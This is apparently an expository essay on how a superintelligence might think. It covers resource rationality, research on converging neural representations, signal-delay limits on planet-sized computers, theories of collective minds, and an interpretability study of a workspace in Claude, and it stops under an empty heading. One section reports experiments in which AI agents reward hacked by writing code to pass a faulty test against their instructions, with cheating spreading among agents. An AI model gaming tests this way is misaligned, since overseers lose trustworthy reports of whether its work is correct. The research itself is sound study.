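Even a superintelligence may not have enough computation for harder problems. Suppose a chess program examines every possible continuation, and each position has 30 legal moves. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a million times as fast could look only about four moves further. A superintelligence could do without subgoals on problems that are small for it, but would need some shortcut on larger ones. That shortcut might not be a subgoal. Strong Go programs, for example, estimate the chance of winning from each position.

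Griffiths calls the study of how to use limited resources well "resource rationality". An ideal rational agent chooses the best action, whereas a resource-rational agent also chooses how much to think:

Value of thinking = expected utility of the action it leads to − cost of the thinking

Suppose a traveller's best route so far has an expected utility of 10, and ten more minutes with the map would raise this to 11. If the delay lowers utility by 2, the traveller should set off now. A mind that thought a thousand times faster would lose only 0.002 by doing the same planning, so it should keep looking. A quick guess that is sensible for a human can therefore be careless for a superintelligence.

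In a talk published by the website Edge, Griffiths adds that a superintelligence would need a theory like this to understand people. It should realise, for instance, that our failure to cure cancer doesn't mean we aren't interested in curing it.

### Removing a limit to see what remains

We can turn Griffiths's explanation into a method for predicting which human traits a superintelligence would share:

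1. Find the limit that a human trait helps people cope with.
2. Suppose that the system doesn't face this limit, or faces a looser one.
3. Ask whether the system would still have a use for the trait.

The second step usually means loosening a limit. As Yampolskiy points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), all software needs hardware to store, move and process information, so physics always imposes some limit.

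Working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at once, is limited to a handful of unrelated items. *Less is More* (2025) attributes this to the brain's tight energy budget. A system with its own power station would not need so low a limit. But the work of relating items grows faster than their number: four items form six pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. So a superintelligence would probably still concentrate on part of what it knew, though that part could be far larger than what people can keep in mind.

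People get around their small working memory by chunking, which means treating several items as one. Someone who has to remember the digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 1, 9, 6, 9 can store them as two years, 1945 and 1969. A system with a large working memory wouldn't need chunks for this, but it would still need them to learn from experience, as in the example with 50 features, where storing every combination soon becomes impossible. So we should expect a superintelligence to use chunks, though they might be much bigger than ours and might not match any human concept.

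Language helps people cope with limited communication. If a spoken word carries about 10 bits of information, someone speaking at 150 words a minute transmits 25 bits a second. An ordinary network connection of one gigabit a second is 40 million times as fast, and identical AI systems could use it to directly copy what they had learned to one another. They would have little need for language among themselves, unless distance slowed their signals. Systems with different designs would still need some shared code to communicate, and any system that dealt with people would need human language.

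The method depends on correctly explaining why a trait exists, and there is more than one explanation for the structure of language. Griffiths mentions a theory that sentences consist of reusable parts because people have limited time to pass on what they know. Minsky thought that clauses reflect the structure of thought, since a mind that can treat an earlier thought as one part of a new thought can use the same machinery repeatedly. Systems that copy knowledge directly might have no use for this structure if the first explanation is right, but they would need it even if they never spoke if Minsky is right. A system that learned from human writing might also keep a trait that it no longer needed.

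### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers can't compare human minds with alien ones, but they can compare neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows of the same world.

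Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The first and last resemble Minsky's sparseness principle.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. In this world, certain networks learn to measure the similarity of two things, a and b, by how often they occur together, apart from a constant:

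Similarity = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose snow and skis each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%. That is 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the network treats them as similar. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same in the pictures as in the descriptions, and a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and descriptions don't match this closely. For example, Huh and colleagues point out that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image.

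Huh and colleagues tested real networks on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model rated most similar, and the ten other captions that a language model rated most similar to the image's own caption. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches out of ten. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

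### Disputes about the measurements

The score depends heavily on the number of images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model with a language model and found that the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Both models may match a car with the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The score was stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

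Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a larger collection makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours are then closer together. This explains at least part of the fall. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test, so the difference between pictures and text seems to be real.

Larger networks can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Their lists of numbers are longer, and researchers can search more of their layers for the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to find the scores expected by chance. On one measure that compares all the distances between inputs, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell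 from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure that compares nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are alike, but not on how far apart all the inputs are.

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself can remove a trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement is growing on close neighbours and the broader pattern of relations, but much less on exact distances.

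Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer aligned better with vision as they improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that the trend returned with detailed captions written by people (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026). The correlation between alignment and general-knowledge test scores was 0.66 with these captions and 0.46 with the Wikipedia ones. Alignment between pictures and text rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, which also affects the alignment score.

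Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and success on mathematical problems. Two systems might therefore treat the same scenes as alike and still reason very differently.

### Shared data as a rival explanation

Networks might also converge because they learn from the same people, who chose what to photograph, wrote the captions and put both on the internet. Koepke and colleagues say we would expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends a form of convergence, but acknowledges that large models can't have completely independent training data, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world "remains an open question".

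Similar designs could have the same effect. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that training made language models less alike, lowering their similarity score from 0.864 to 0.612. But *Displacement Geometry*, using a different measure, found almost no similarity between untrained models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a model's design family predicted alignment better than its developer or data source did.

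*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that models trained on entirely different languages learned similar representations. Researchers then used these representations to predict brain activity in native speakers of English, Chinese and French as they listened to a story. Predictions fitted to speakers of one language also worked for speakers of another. This makes overlapping training text a less likely explanation for the similarity, but all the writers and listeners were human, with similar bodies and needs. A stronger test would use networks trained on data that people neither produced nor selected.

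The closest test of Minsky's own example comes from *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which found that many kinds of language model represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10, for instance, has the same value at 3, 13 and 23. The same periods appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Fu and colleagues attribute the similarity between models to shared data and to the way models divide text into tokens. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10, the patterns presumably reflect the human habit of writing numbers in base ten, which aliens might not share.

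Fu and colleagues also trained networks of different designs on identical text. They could work out a number's last digit from the representations in a transformer, the design behind most language models, but not from those in an LSTM, an older design, although both had the repeating patterns. In networks that learned only addition, the representation depended on how numbers were split into tokens. Networks that had to add long numbers in pieces learned to represent numbers in circles, like the hours on a clock. When each number was a single token, the representation varied with the training method. Even if Minsky is right that every mind would discover the same arithmetic, minds could represent numbers in different ways.

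## Very large systems and whether they would be one mind

The speed of light also limits every problem-solver, and large ones most of all. A superintelligence might add hardware until it filled a city or a planet. Its parts would then wait longer for each other's messages, and at some size they might stop working as one mind.

### How long signals take

Light travels 299,792 kilometres a second. Earth is 12,756 kilometres wide at the equator and Jupiter is about 139,820 kilometres wide on average, so the shortest possible delays from one side to the other are:

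Earth: 12,756 / 299,792 ≈ 0.043 seconds

Jupiter: 139,820 / 299,792 ≈ 0.47 seconds

These delays are short for a person but long for a computer. A 1 GHz processor completes a billion cycles a second, so it would complete about 470 million while a signal crossed Jupiter. On a scale where each cycle lasts one second, the signal would take 15 years to arrive and a reply another 15.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares this delay with the time a system needs for one step of its work:

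S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

The human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and a neuron needs about a thousandth of a second per step. The brain's S, the number of steps a signal takes to cross it, is therefore about 1. A computer the width of Jupiter with 1 GHz processors would have an S of 470 million.

### The trade-off between size, speed and unity

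For a computer to be as unified as the brain by this measure, we have to limit either its size or its speed. At a billion steps a second, it could be at most 30 centimetres wide. If it were as wide as Jupiter, it could take only about two steps a second.

Sandberg applies the same reasoning to software that thinks like a human. The human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a human-like mind running at normal speed could be about 30,000 kilometres wide before delays began to slow it down. It could spread across Earth but not across Jupiter. If it ran 10,000 times faster, like the emulation in Bostrom's example, it would have to fit within three kilometres.

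A large computer would also waste most of its computing power if its processors worked in step. A computer ten times as wide would hold 1,000 times as many processors. It could do 1,000 times as much work if they worked separately, but only 100 times as much if they all waited for a signal to cross the machine before each step, because each would then run at a tenth of the speed.

Wiring is another reason to keep most of the work local. Sandberg sketches a computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and processing nodes 0.3 millimetres wide. Each node has 100 links, and only one of them goes to a distant part of the sphere, but these long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick around an interior full of wiring. A node could complete about 40 billion steps while it waited for a typical message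 from far away.

Heat has a similar effect. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg points out that a big computer has little surface for its volume through which to lose heat. In one example, slowing the processors to about 3% of full speed reduces the heat a thousandfold, so the computer's radius can grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The parts that can stay in step become about 32 times as wide, but the whole computer becomes 1,000 times as wide, so it contains about 32,000 times as many of these parts.

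A small system can be less unified than a large one if its parts are fast enough. Sandberg imagines a swarm of computers orbiting a star at Earth's distance from the Sun, where a message takes 11 minutes on average, and a 100-kilometre ball of extremely dense matter that computes with nuclear reactions. The ball's S is over 400,000 times the swarm's because its parts do far more computation while a message travels.

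### What delays leave open

These calculations favour semi-independent parts, but they don't determine how the parts are organised. Sandberg notes that the brain copes with delays by using fast, low-level systems for most perception and movement, while slower systems step in when needed. People still experience themselves as one mind. He guesses that a much larger mind could use the same arrangement with more levels, and that its highest levels would be very slow.

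Other arrangements would work. One part could make long-term plans and leave the details to the rest, much as engineers do with Mars rovers. A signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the engineers send instructions in advance and let the rover steer around rocks by itself. A planet-sized computer could also hold millions of copies of one program, or a society of different minds that trade with each other.

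Whether we should call any of these systems one mind depends on what we mean by "one mind". If we mean that every part can immediately use what any other part knows, a fast system the size of a planet can't be one mind, because signals limited by the speed of light take too long to cross it. If we mean that all the parts work towards the same goals, it could still be one mind despite the delays, since the rover and the engineers work towards the same goals across millions of kilometres. We might also mean that the system has a single stream of experience, which we can't determine by measuring delays.

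### Minds made of smaller agents

Some theorists think we can describe minds of every size in the same way. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many agents, each of which does something too simple to require a mind. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, one agent might find a block, another might pick it up and another might put it in place, though none of them has a concept of a tower.

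Minsky also thought that an agent loses influence when the agents below it argue for too long. If a child's urge to build a tower conflicts with an urge to knock it down, the child may stop playing and go to eat. In a computer the size of Jupiter, two parts on opposite sides need 0.94 seconds to exchange a question and an answer, so a dispute that took ten exchanges to settle would last over nine billion cycles. By Minsky's reasoning, we would expect groups of nearby parts, which can agree much sooner, to take control in the meantime.

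We can describe a hospital, an ant colony or a laptop as a society of simpler agents, just as Minsky described the mind. His idea therefore predicts little about a system until someone specifies which agents it has and how they settle disputes.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to make the idea more precise in 2025. He wants a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that holds for the parts of a person, a whole person, a company or a country. He proposes that agents at every scale are coalitions of smaller agents that cooperate and compete.

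Ngo argues that the theory of ideal rational agents handles coalitions badly. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much of a cake as possible, and they merge into one ideal rational agent. Under certain assumptions, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the new agent's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, giving Alice the whole cake has a utility of 0.6 and sharing it equally has a utility of 0.5, so the agent gives Alice everything. If their weights are equal, every division has a utility of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer a fair division.

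Ngo suggests that Alice and Bob should instead agree on a procedure for making decisions, such as letting one of them cut the cake and the other choose a piece. Distant regions of a planet-sized computer might use such procedures to divide up energy, because each region would know its own needs best and could exaggerate them. If so, the whole computer might not meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A coalition may prefer tossing a coin for the cake to giving it to either member, and an ideal rational agent would never have that preference.

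A critic of Ngo's proposal objected that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends, and that even a lump of material could count as a coalition of molecules. Ngo replied that the division ends with agents that have very simple jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second. But some useful agents don't seem to be coalitions. A basic chess engine, for example, has one goal and one search procedure, and no parts that bargain with each other. Ngo accepts that the theory needs much more mathematics before it can predict which coalitions would form.

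Agency may differ between scales, because parts have more reason to cooperate at some scales than at others. An animal's cells survive or die together, so evolution has favoured cells that cooperate closely. People in a community can succeed at one another's expense, so they have more reason to compete. AI training might favour close cooperation, as evolution did in cells. If developers train all the parts of a system towards one result, the parts may never develop conflicting interests, however large the system becomes. This prediction is more specific than the claim that agency looks alike at every scale.

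### How far a system's goals reach

The biologist Michael Levin compares minds by the size of their goals. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) defines a system's "cognitive light cone" as the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to influence. Levin uses "goal" to mean a state that a system works to reach or maintain, as a thermostat maintains a temperature, so a system can have goals without being conscious of them.

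A tick reacts to what is next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers much more, but Levin doubts that anyone could get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Some people worry about the distant future of the Sun. Levin calls the range of space and time that a system can care about its light cone. He sets no upper limit on its size, and expects engineers to build systems with larger light cones than ours.

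Levin also thinks that one body can contain many selves with different light cones. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he argues that all known minds are collective intelligences, because they all consist of parts. A cell, for example, maintains its own chemistry while helping to maintain an organ that is far larger and may outlive it.

On this view, a planet-sized computer could be many selves and one self at the same time, because the number of selves we count would depend on how far ahead we look. If a fault would destroy a circuit within a millisecond, only the parts within 300 kilometres could even receive a signal about it in time, but every part could contribute to a goal that would take a year to reach.

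We can easily find light cones in things that we wouldn't call minds. An automatic network that kept an atmospheric gas at a fixed level for a century would have a planet-sized goal, but it could be about as intelligent as a thermostat. A large light cone is therefore poor evidence of intelligence. An unfamiliar system's goals are also hard to work out, as Levin acknowledges.

Levin argues that we should judge a description of a system by whether it helps people predict and control that system. His best example is cancer. He suggests that when a cell loses electrical contact with its neighbours, its goals shrink from maintaining an organ to feeding and multiplying by itself. If so, researchers should be able to cause or prevent cancer-like behaviour by changing electrical signals. Levin reports that they have done both in tadpoles, making normal pigment cells spread like cancer without altering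 their genes, and blocking tumours that human cancer genes would usually cause.

These experiments support Levin's account of cells, but we can't assume a large computer would fail the same way. Cells descend from organisms that lived alone, so they have older goals to return to. If a processor on the far side of Jupiter lost contact with the rest of the computer, it might just continue with its last instructions or stop.

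### Whether a country could have a mind

We can test these theories on a large system that already exists, the United States. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) starts from materialism, the view that consciousness depends only on physical things and how they are organised. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, since rabbits have brains like ours. Most would also accept that aliens with very different bodies could be conscious if they behaved much as we do.

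Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should accept conscious beings whose parts are spread out in space, since it would be arbitrary to insist that a mind's parts must touch. The United States is also a spread-out being, if we count its people as its parts. It processes huge amounts of information, responds to its surroundings, pursues goals, monitors itself and issues statements about its own condition. If those abilities are enough for an alien to be conscious, they should be enough for the United States.

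Schwitzgebel (2012) first presented the argument in *New Paper in Draft* and left open how to respond to it. We could accept that the United States is probably conscious, reject materialism because it leads to this conclusion, look for a relevant difference between the country and the aliens, or decide that this style of philosophy isn't reliable.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer proposed that a group can't be conscious if it has conscious members who play a certain kind of role in how it works. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel replied that this rule might not exclude every real group and seems designed to avoid an unwelcome result. He also found it odd that a group's consciousness should depend on details of what goes on inside its members. For example, if we replaced every citizen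 with an unconscious machine that did the same things, Kammerer's rule would no longer give a reason to deny that the country was conscious.

The argument concerns consciousness, but it also creates a problem for theories of cognition that apply at any scale. The United States fits Minsky's description of a mind as a society of simpler agents, Ngo's as a coalition of competing interests, and Levin's as a system with goals, which in this case span the planet and many decades. Either countries have minds, or a system must do more than fit these descriptions to have one.

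A more practical question is when it helps to treat a country as one agent. Using Dennett's intentional stance, we can predict that the United States would respond if another country attacked it. To predict its next budget, we would do better to look at its parties, voters and lobbyists. With a good theory of large minds, we could tell in advance which approach will work, but none of the three theories lets us do this reliably yet.

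### Firms and states as models of superintelligence

Some writers have used organisations to think about superintelligence, especially the collective form that Bostrom described. In the essay *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo suggests that if developers train many AI agents together, we should consider what the group can do as well as what each agent can do. If the agents cooperate, it may be useful to think of the group as a single AI.

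Organisations give us evidence about how large systems cope with delays. In the 18th century, a letter from London could take about six months to reach the East India Company's officials in Calcutta. The directors couldn't approve each decision, so they had to give the officials a lot of freedom. Some officials used it to enrich themselves or to fight wars that the directors didn't want.

The delays gave the officials freedom, but their own ambitions determined how they used it. The parts of a superintelligence might not have private ambitions. If they were copies of a single AI system, they wouldn't need wages and might all have the same goals. They could share what they learned by copying it directly, and a company could put a copy of its best engineer on every project. An AI collective might therefore be much more unified than any firm or state.

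Copies would also lack one of the main strengths of a human organisation, the differences between its members. If three people check a bridge design, each has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. Three identical copies of an AI might all miss the same flaws, which would leave the chance at 10%.

Organisations remain a poor guide to quality superintelligence. A firm can design an aircraft that no single employee fully understands, but each part still has an employee who understands it.

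### What happens in groups of AI agents

Researchers can now study collectives of AI agents directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents learn to reward hack from each other. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code. One test was wrong, like a calculator test that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could write correct code and fail that test, or report the mistake. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required, although its instructions forbade this.

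Most of the experiments used a model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its copies worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them also cheated.

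Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. In some networks an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, while in others Vaid shuffled the links.

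On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the shuffled networks and 26% in the others, but the experiment was too small to show whether this difference was real. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

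In each network, at most six of the 191 agents that Vaid hadn't planted, or about 3%, could see the planted cheat at first, so most of the 11% must have started cheating for another reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, so seeing failure may have prompted some of the cheating in the networks. The figures of 44% and 2% may also exaggerate how much neighbours influence each other, because anything that tempts a whole area of the network to cheat would make cheats appear side by side. The experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw are stronger evidence of influence.

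Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When agents were told only that they belonged to a team and saw an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. The task and the model both mattered a great deal. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

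The agents in each of these networks had the same model and the same rule against cheating, but some cheated and others didn't, depending partly on what they had seen. So we can't assume that copies of one AI will behave alike. These agents were not trying to be one mind, since each had its own copy of the task and nobody asked them to reach a joint decision. But in a computer the size of a planet, copies in different places would see different things all the time, and testing one copy by itself would not tell us how they would behave together.

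## Predictions drawn from the human mind, and a test inside a language model

Cognitive scientists have studied one general intelligence closely, the human mind. To apply their theories to a superintelligence, we need a reason to think it would resemble us. It might inherit human traits if its makers copied a brain or trained it on what people have produced. It might also resemble us if any mind has to work in a certain way to solve hard problems.

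### Schneider's predictions about alien minds

The clearest attempt to apply cognitive science to a superintelligence concerns extraterrestrials. *Alien minds* (Schneider, 2015) argues that the most sophisticated alien civilisations will be forms of AI, and will tend to be superintelligent. Schneider, a philosopher, gives some reasons in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. A computer, unlike a brain, doesn't have to fit inside a skull. And if humans are typical, a species may take only a few hundred years to go from biological to artificial intelligence.

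Schneider's predictions need a further premise, that some of these AIs derive from brains. According to the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, she thinks that reverse-engineering a brain is probably the quick way to make a conscious machine, so AIs of this kind are likely to be common. The blog lists five tentative predictions about them:

1. The brain of the species that built the AI will offer clues to how the AI thinks.
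2. The AI may have viewpoint-invariant representations, which let it recognise an object from any angle.
3. Its thoughts will be language-like. They will consist of reusable parts, and one thought will be able to form part of another.
4. It may have one or more global workspaces, small shared stores whose contents are available to the rest of the mind.
5. We can understand its thinking by functional decomposition, which means dividing the system into parts and working out what each part does.

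Only the first prediction depends entirely on copying. If engineers on another planet had copied the brain of an octopus-like species, studying that species would help us understand the AI until it redesigned itself. Schneider accepts in the Nautilus essay that a self-improving AI could quickly become unrecognisable, unless it chose to keep the features of its original species. For an AI not copied from a brain, we would have to look for clues elsewhere, such as in its training data. For example, training data can help explain why GPT-4 counts to 30 more reliably than to 29.

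A mind might need viewpoint-invariant representations whatever its origin. Suppose a robot sees a cup from 200 angles. If it recognises all the views as one cup, it has to learn only once that cups break, rather than separately for each view. An AI that never dealt with physical objects would have less use for this ability.

The case for thoughts with reusable parts is similar. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, a mind can form 100 million thoughts of the form "dogs chase cats" from 1,100 parts. No mind could learn that many thoughts one at a time from experience. But equations, diagrams and computer programs also have reusable parts, so an alien's thoughts could have them too without being much like sentences.

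Conscious Entities remarks that an AI without these two abilities surely wouldn't be very bright. The remark points to a problem for the whole approach, because the predictions that hold for any capable mind are fairly obvious, while the more surprising ones depend on how the particular mind was built.

The fifth prediction depends on the system having parts with distinct jobs. We can understand a car by studying its parts because its brakes and engine do different things. In a neural network, the same units may take part in thousands of tasks, so researchers may need to look for patterns of activity instead of separate components.

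The prediction about workspaces could rest on either inheritance or need. Conscious Entities asks why a mind would have more than one workspace, since a workspace is useful because everything shares it. Signal delays could be a reason, because a planet-sized computer might need a fast workspace in each region.

Schneider's own essay contains an argument against the prediction. In humans, conscious thought is most useful for new tasks that require attention. A superintelligence would already be an expert in everything, so it might not need slow deliberation, just as an experienced driver doesn't on a familiar road. But even an expert in everything known would face new tasks when researching open problems, though it might need to deliberate about far fewer things than we do.

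### Shanahan's post-reflective AI

We can also start from the human mind and remove a feature of it. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) removes the deep conviction that there is a self separate from the world.

Because people can distinguish how things seem from how they are, they can wonder whether everything they see is an illusion. Descartes did this and concluded that he, at least, must exist, because he was thinking. Shanahan believes such thinking traps us in questions we can't settle, such as how the mind relates to the body. We find this way of thinking hard to escape because our brains evolved to keep individual organisms alive.

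An AI might give up the idea of a lasting self more easily than a human would. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that regularly split in two and merge, passing on their memories each time. If they had enough time to think between these events, they could do science, but they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. They might conclude only that "there is thought", rather than "I think" as Descartes did. Software could live like this because it is easy to copy. Shanahan calls a mind "post-reflective" if it has faced these questions about the self and moved beyond them.

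Shanahan suggests that we have no reason to expect such an AI to reproduce or improve itself, so the series of ever more intelligent machines that Good imagined might stop with it. This doesn't follow if the AI has goals, because thinking better would help it achieve them whether or not it believed in a lasting self. His choice of limit is also open to dispute, since McGinn blames the same puzzles on concepts that we can't form, and giving up the idea of a self wouldn't let us form them. Shanahan says he wants to widen the range of AIs that people consider and isn't making empirical predictions.

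### Global workspace theory

Schneider's prediction about workspaces is easier to test than Shanahan's idea, because researchers can look for a workspace inside an existing AI. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the underlying theory in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later helped develop a version that describes how neurons could implement a workspace.

According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors for tasks such as seeing, speaking and moving. They work at the same time, mostly separately and without our awareness. They can cooperate on a new task because the brain also has a small shared workspace, which makes any information that enters it available to all of them. For example, if someone hears a crash in the kitchen, the sound can enter the workspace and prompt the person to remember the cat, turn their head and say what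 they heard.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe two signs of a workspace in the human brain. One is "ignition", which happens when a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness. After about a quarter of a second, activity suddenly spreads and persists, whereas a very faint stimulus causes only brief activity in specialised circuits. The other sign is limited capacity. For example, people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

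Information in the workspace has five properties:

- **Report:** people can put it into words.
- **Control:** people can deliberately bring it to mind and hold it there.
- **Reasoning:** people use it to think in steps.
- **Flexible use:** the same information can serve many different tasks.
- **Selectivity:** most of what the brain does never enters the workspace.

These properties define what philosophers call access consciousness. Whether access is enough for experience is a separate and disputed question.

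### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported finding something like a workspace in the company's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), they first looked for representations that a model could put into words, then tested whether these had the other four properties. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

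A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it is likely to write next. The lists in the middle layers are much harder to interpret.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret them with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which works as follows:

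1. Choose a middle layer. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in its list would change the final lists, both for the current token and for later ones. This gives a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Do this for 1,000 samples of text and average the results to get a single table, J.
3. To interpret a list, h, from that layer, multiply it by J and convert the result into token scores in the usual way:

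Token scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own table for converting a final list into scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the list tends to make the model output, now or later.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that appears in only one situation. Suppose one pattern of activity raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in each of 1,000 samples, and another raises it by 5 in one sample and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 0.5 and 0.005, so the J-lens picks out the first pattern.

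The lens links each token to its own pattern. There are more tokens than numbers in a list, so a mixture of enough patterns could reproduce almost any list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only mixtures of a few patterns, usually no more than 25, and call the set of these mixtures the J-space. They can divide any list into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

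### Testing the five properties

To test verbal report, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the J-lens. When they replaced the "soccer" pattern with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby.

We would expect some effect like this, because the lens selects patterns by their influence on words. The researchers therefore used another method to find the model's full representation of each concept, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size.

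The model also had some control over the contents of the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-lens but not in the text. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. A concept was more likely to appear when they told the model to ignore it than when they didn't mention it, just as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

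To test reasoning, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-lens although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions like this, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

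Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number of legs. This difference matters because the "spider" pattern might have contained a trace of the answer "8", in which case the animal swap alone wouldn't show that the model reasons in steps.

To test flexible use, the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across a wider set of subjects and questions, only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked well for countries but badly for numbers. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or the patterns for number words may not match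 how it represents numbers.

To test selectivity, the researchers used passages in Spanish and other languages. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

A test with line lengths gave a similar result. A model has to keep track of the length of a line to know when to start a new one, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the line was. Changing these numbers changed the model's answer but not where it ended its lines.

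### What the model lost without its J-space

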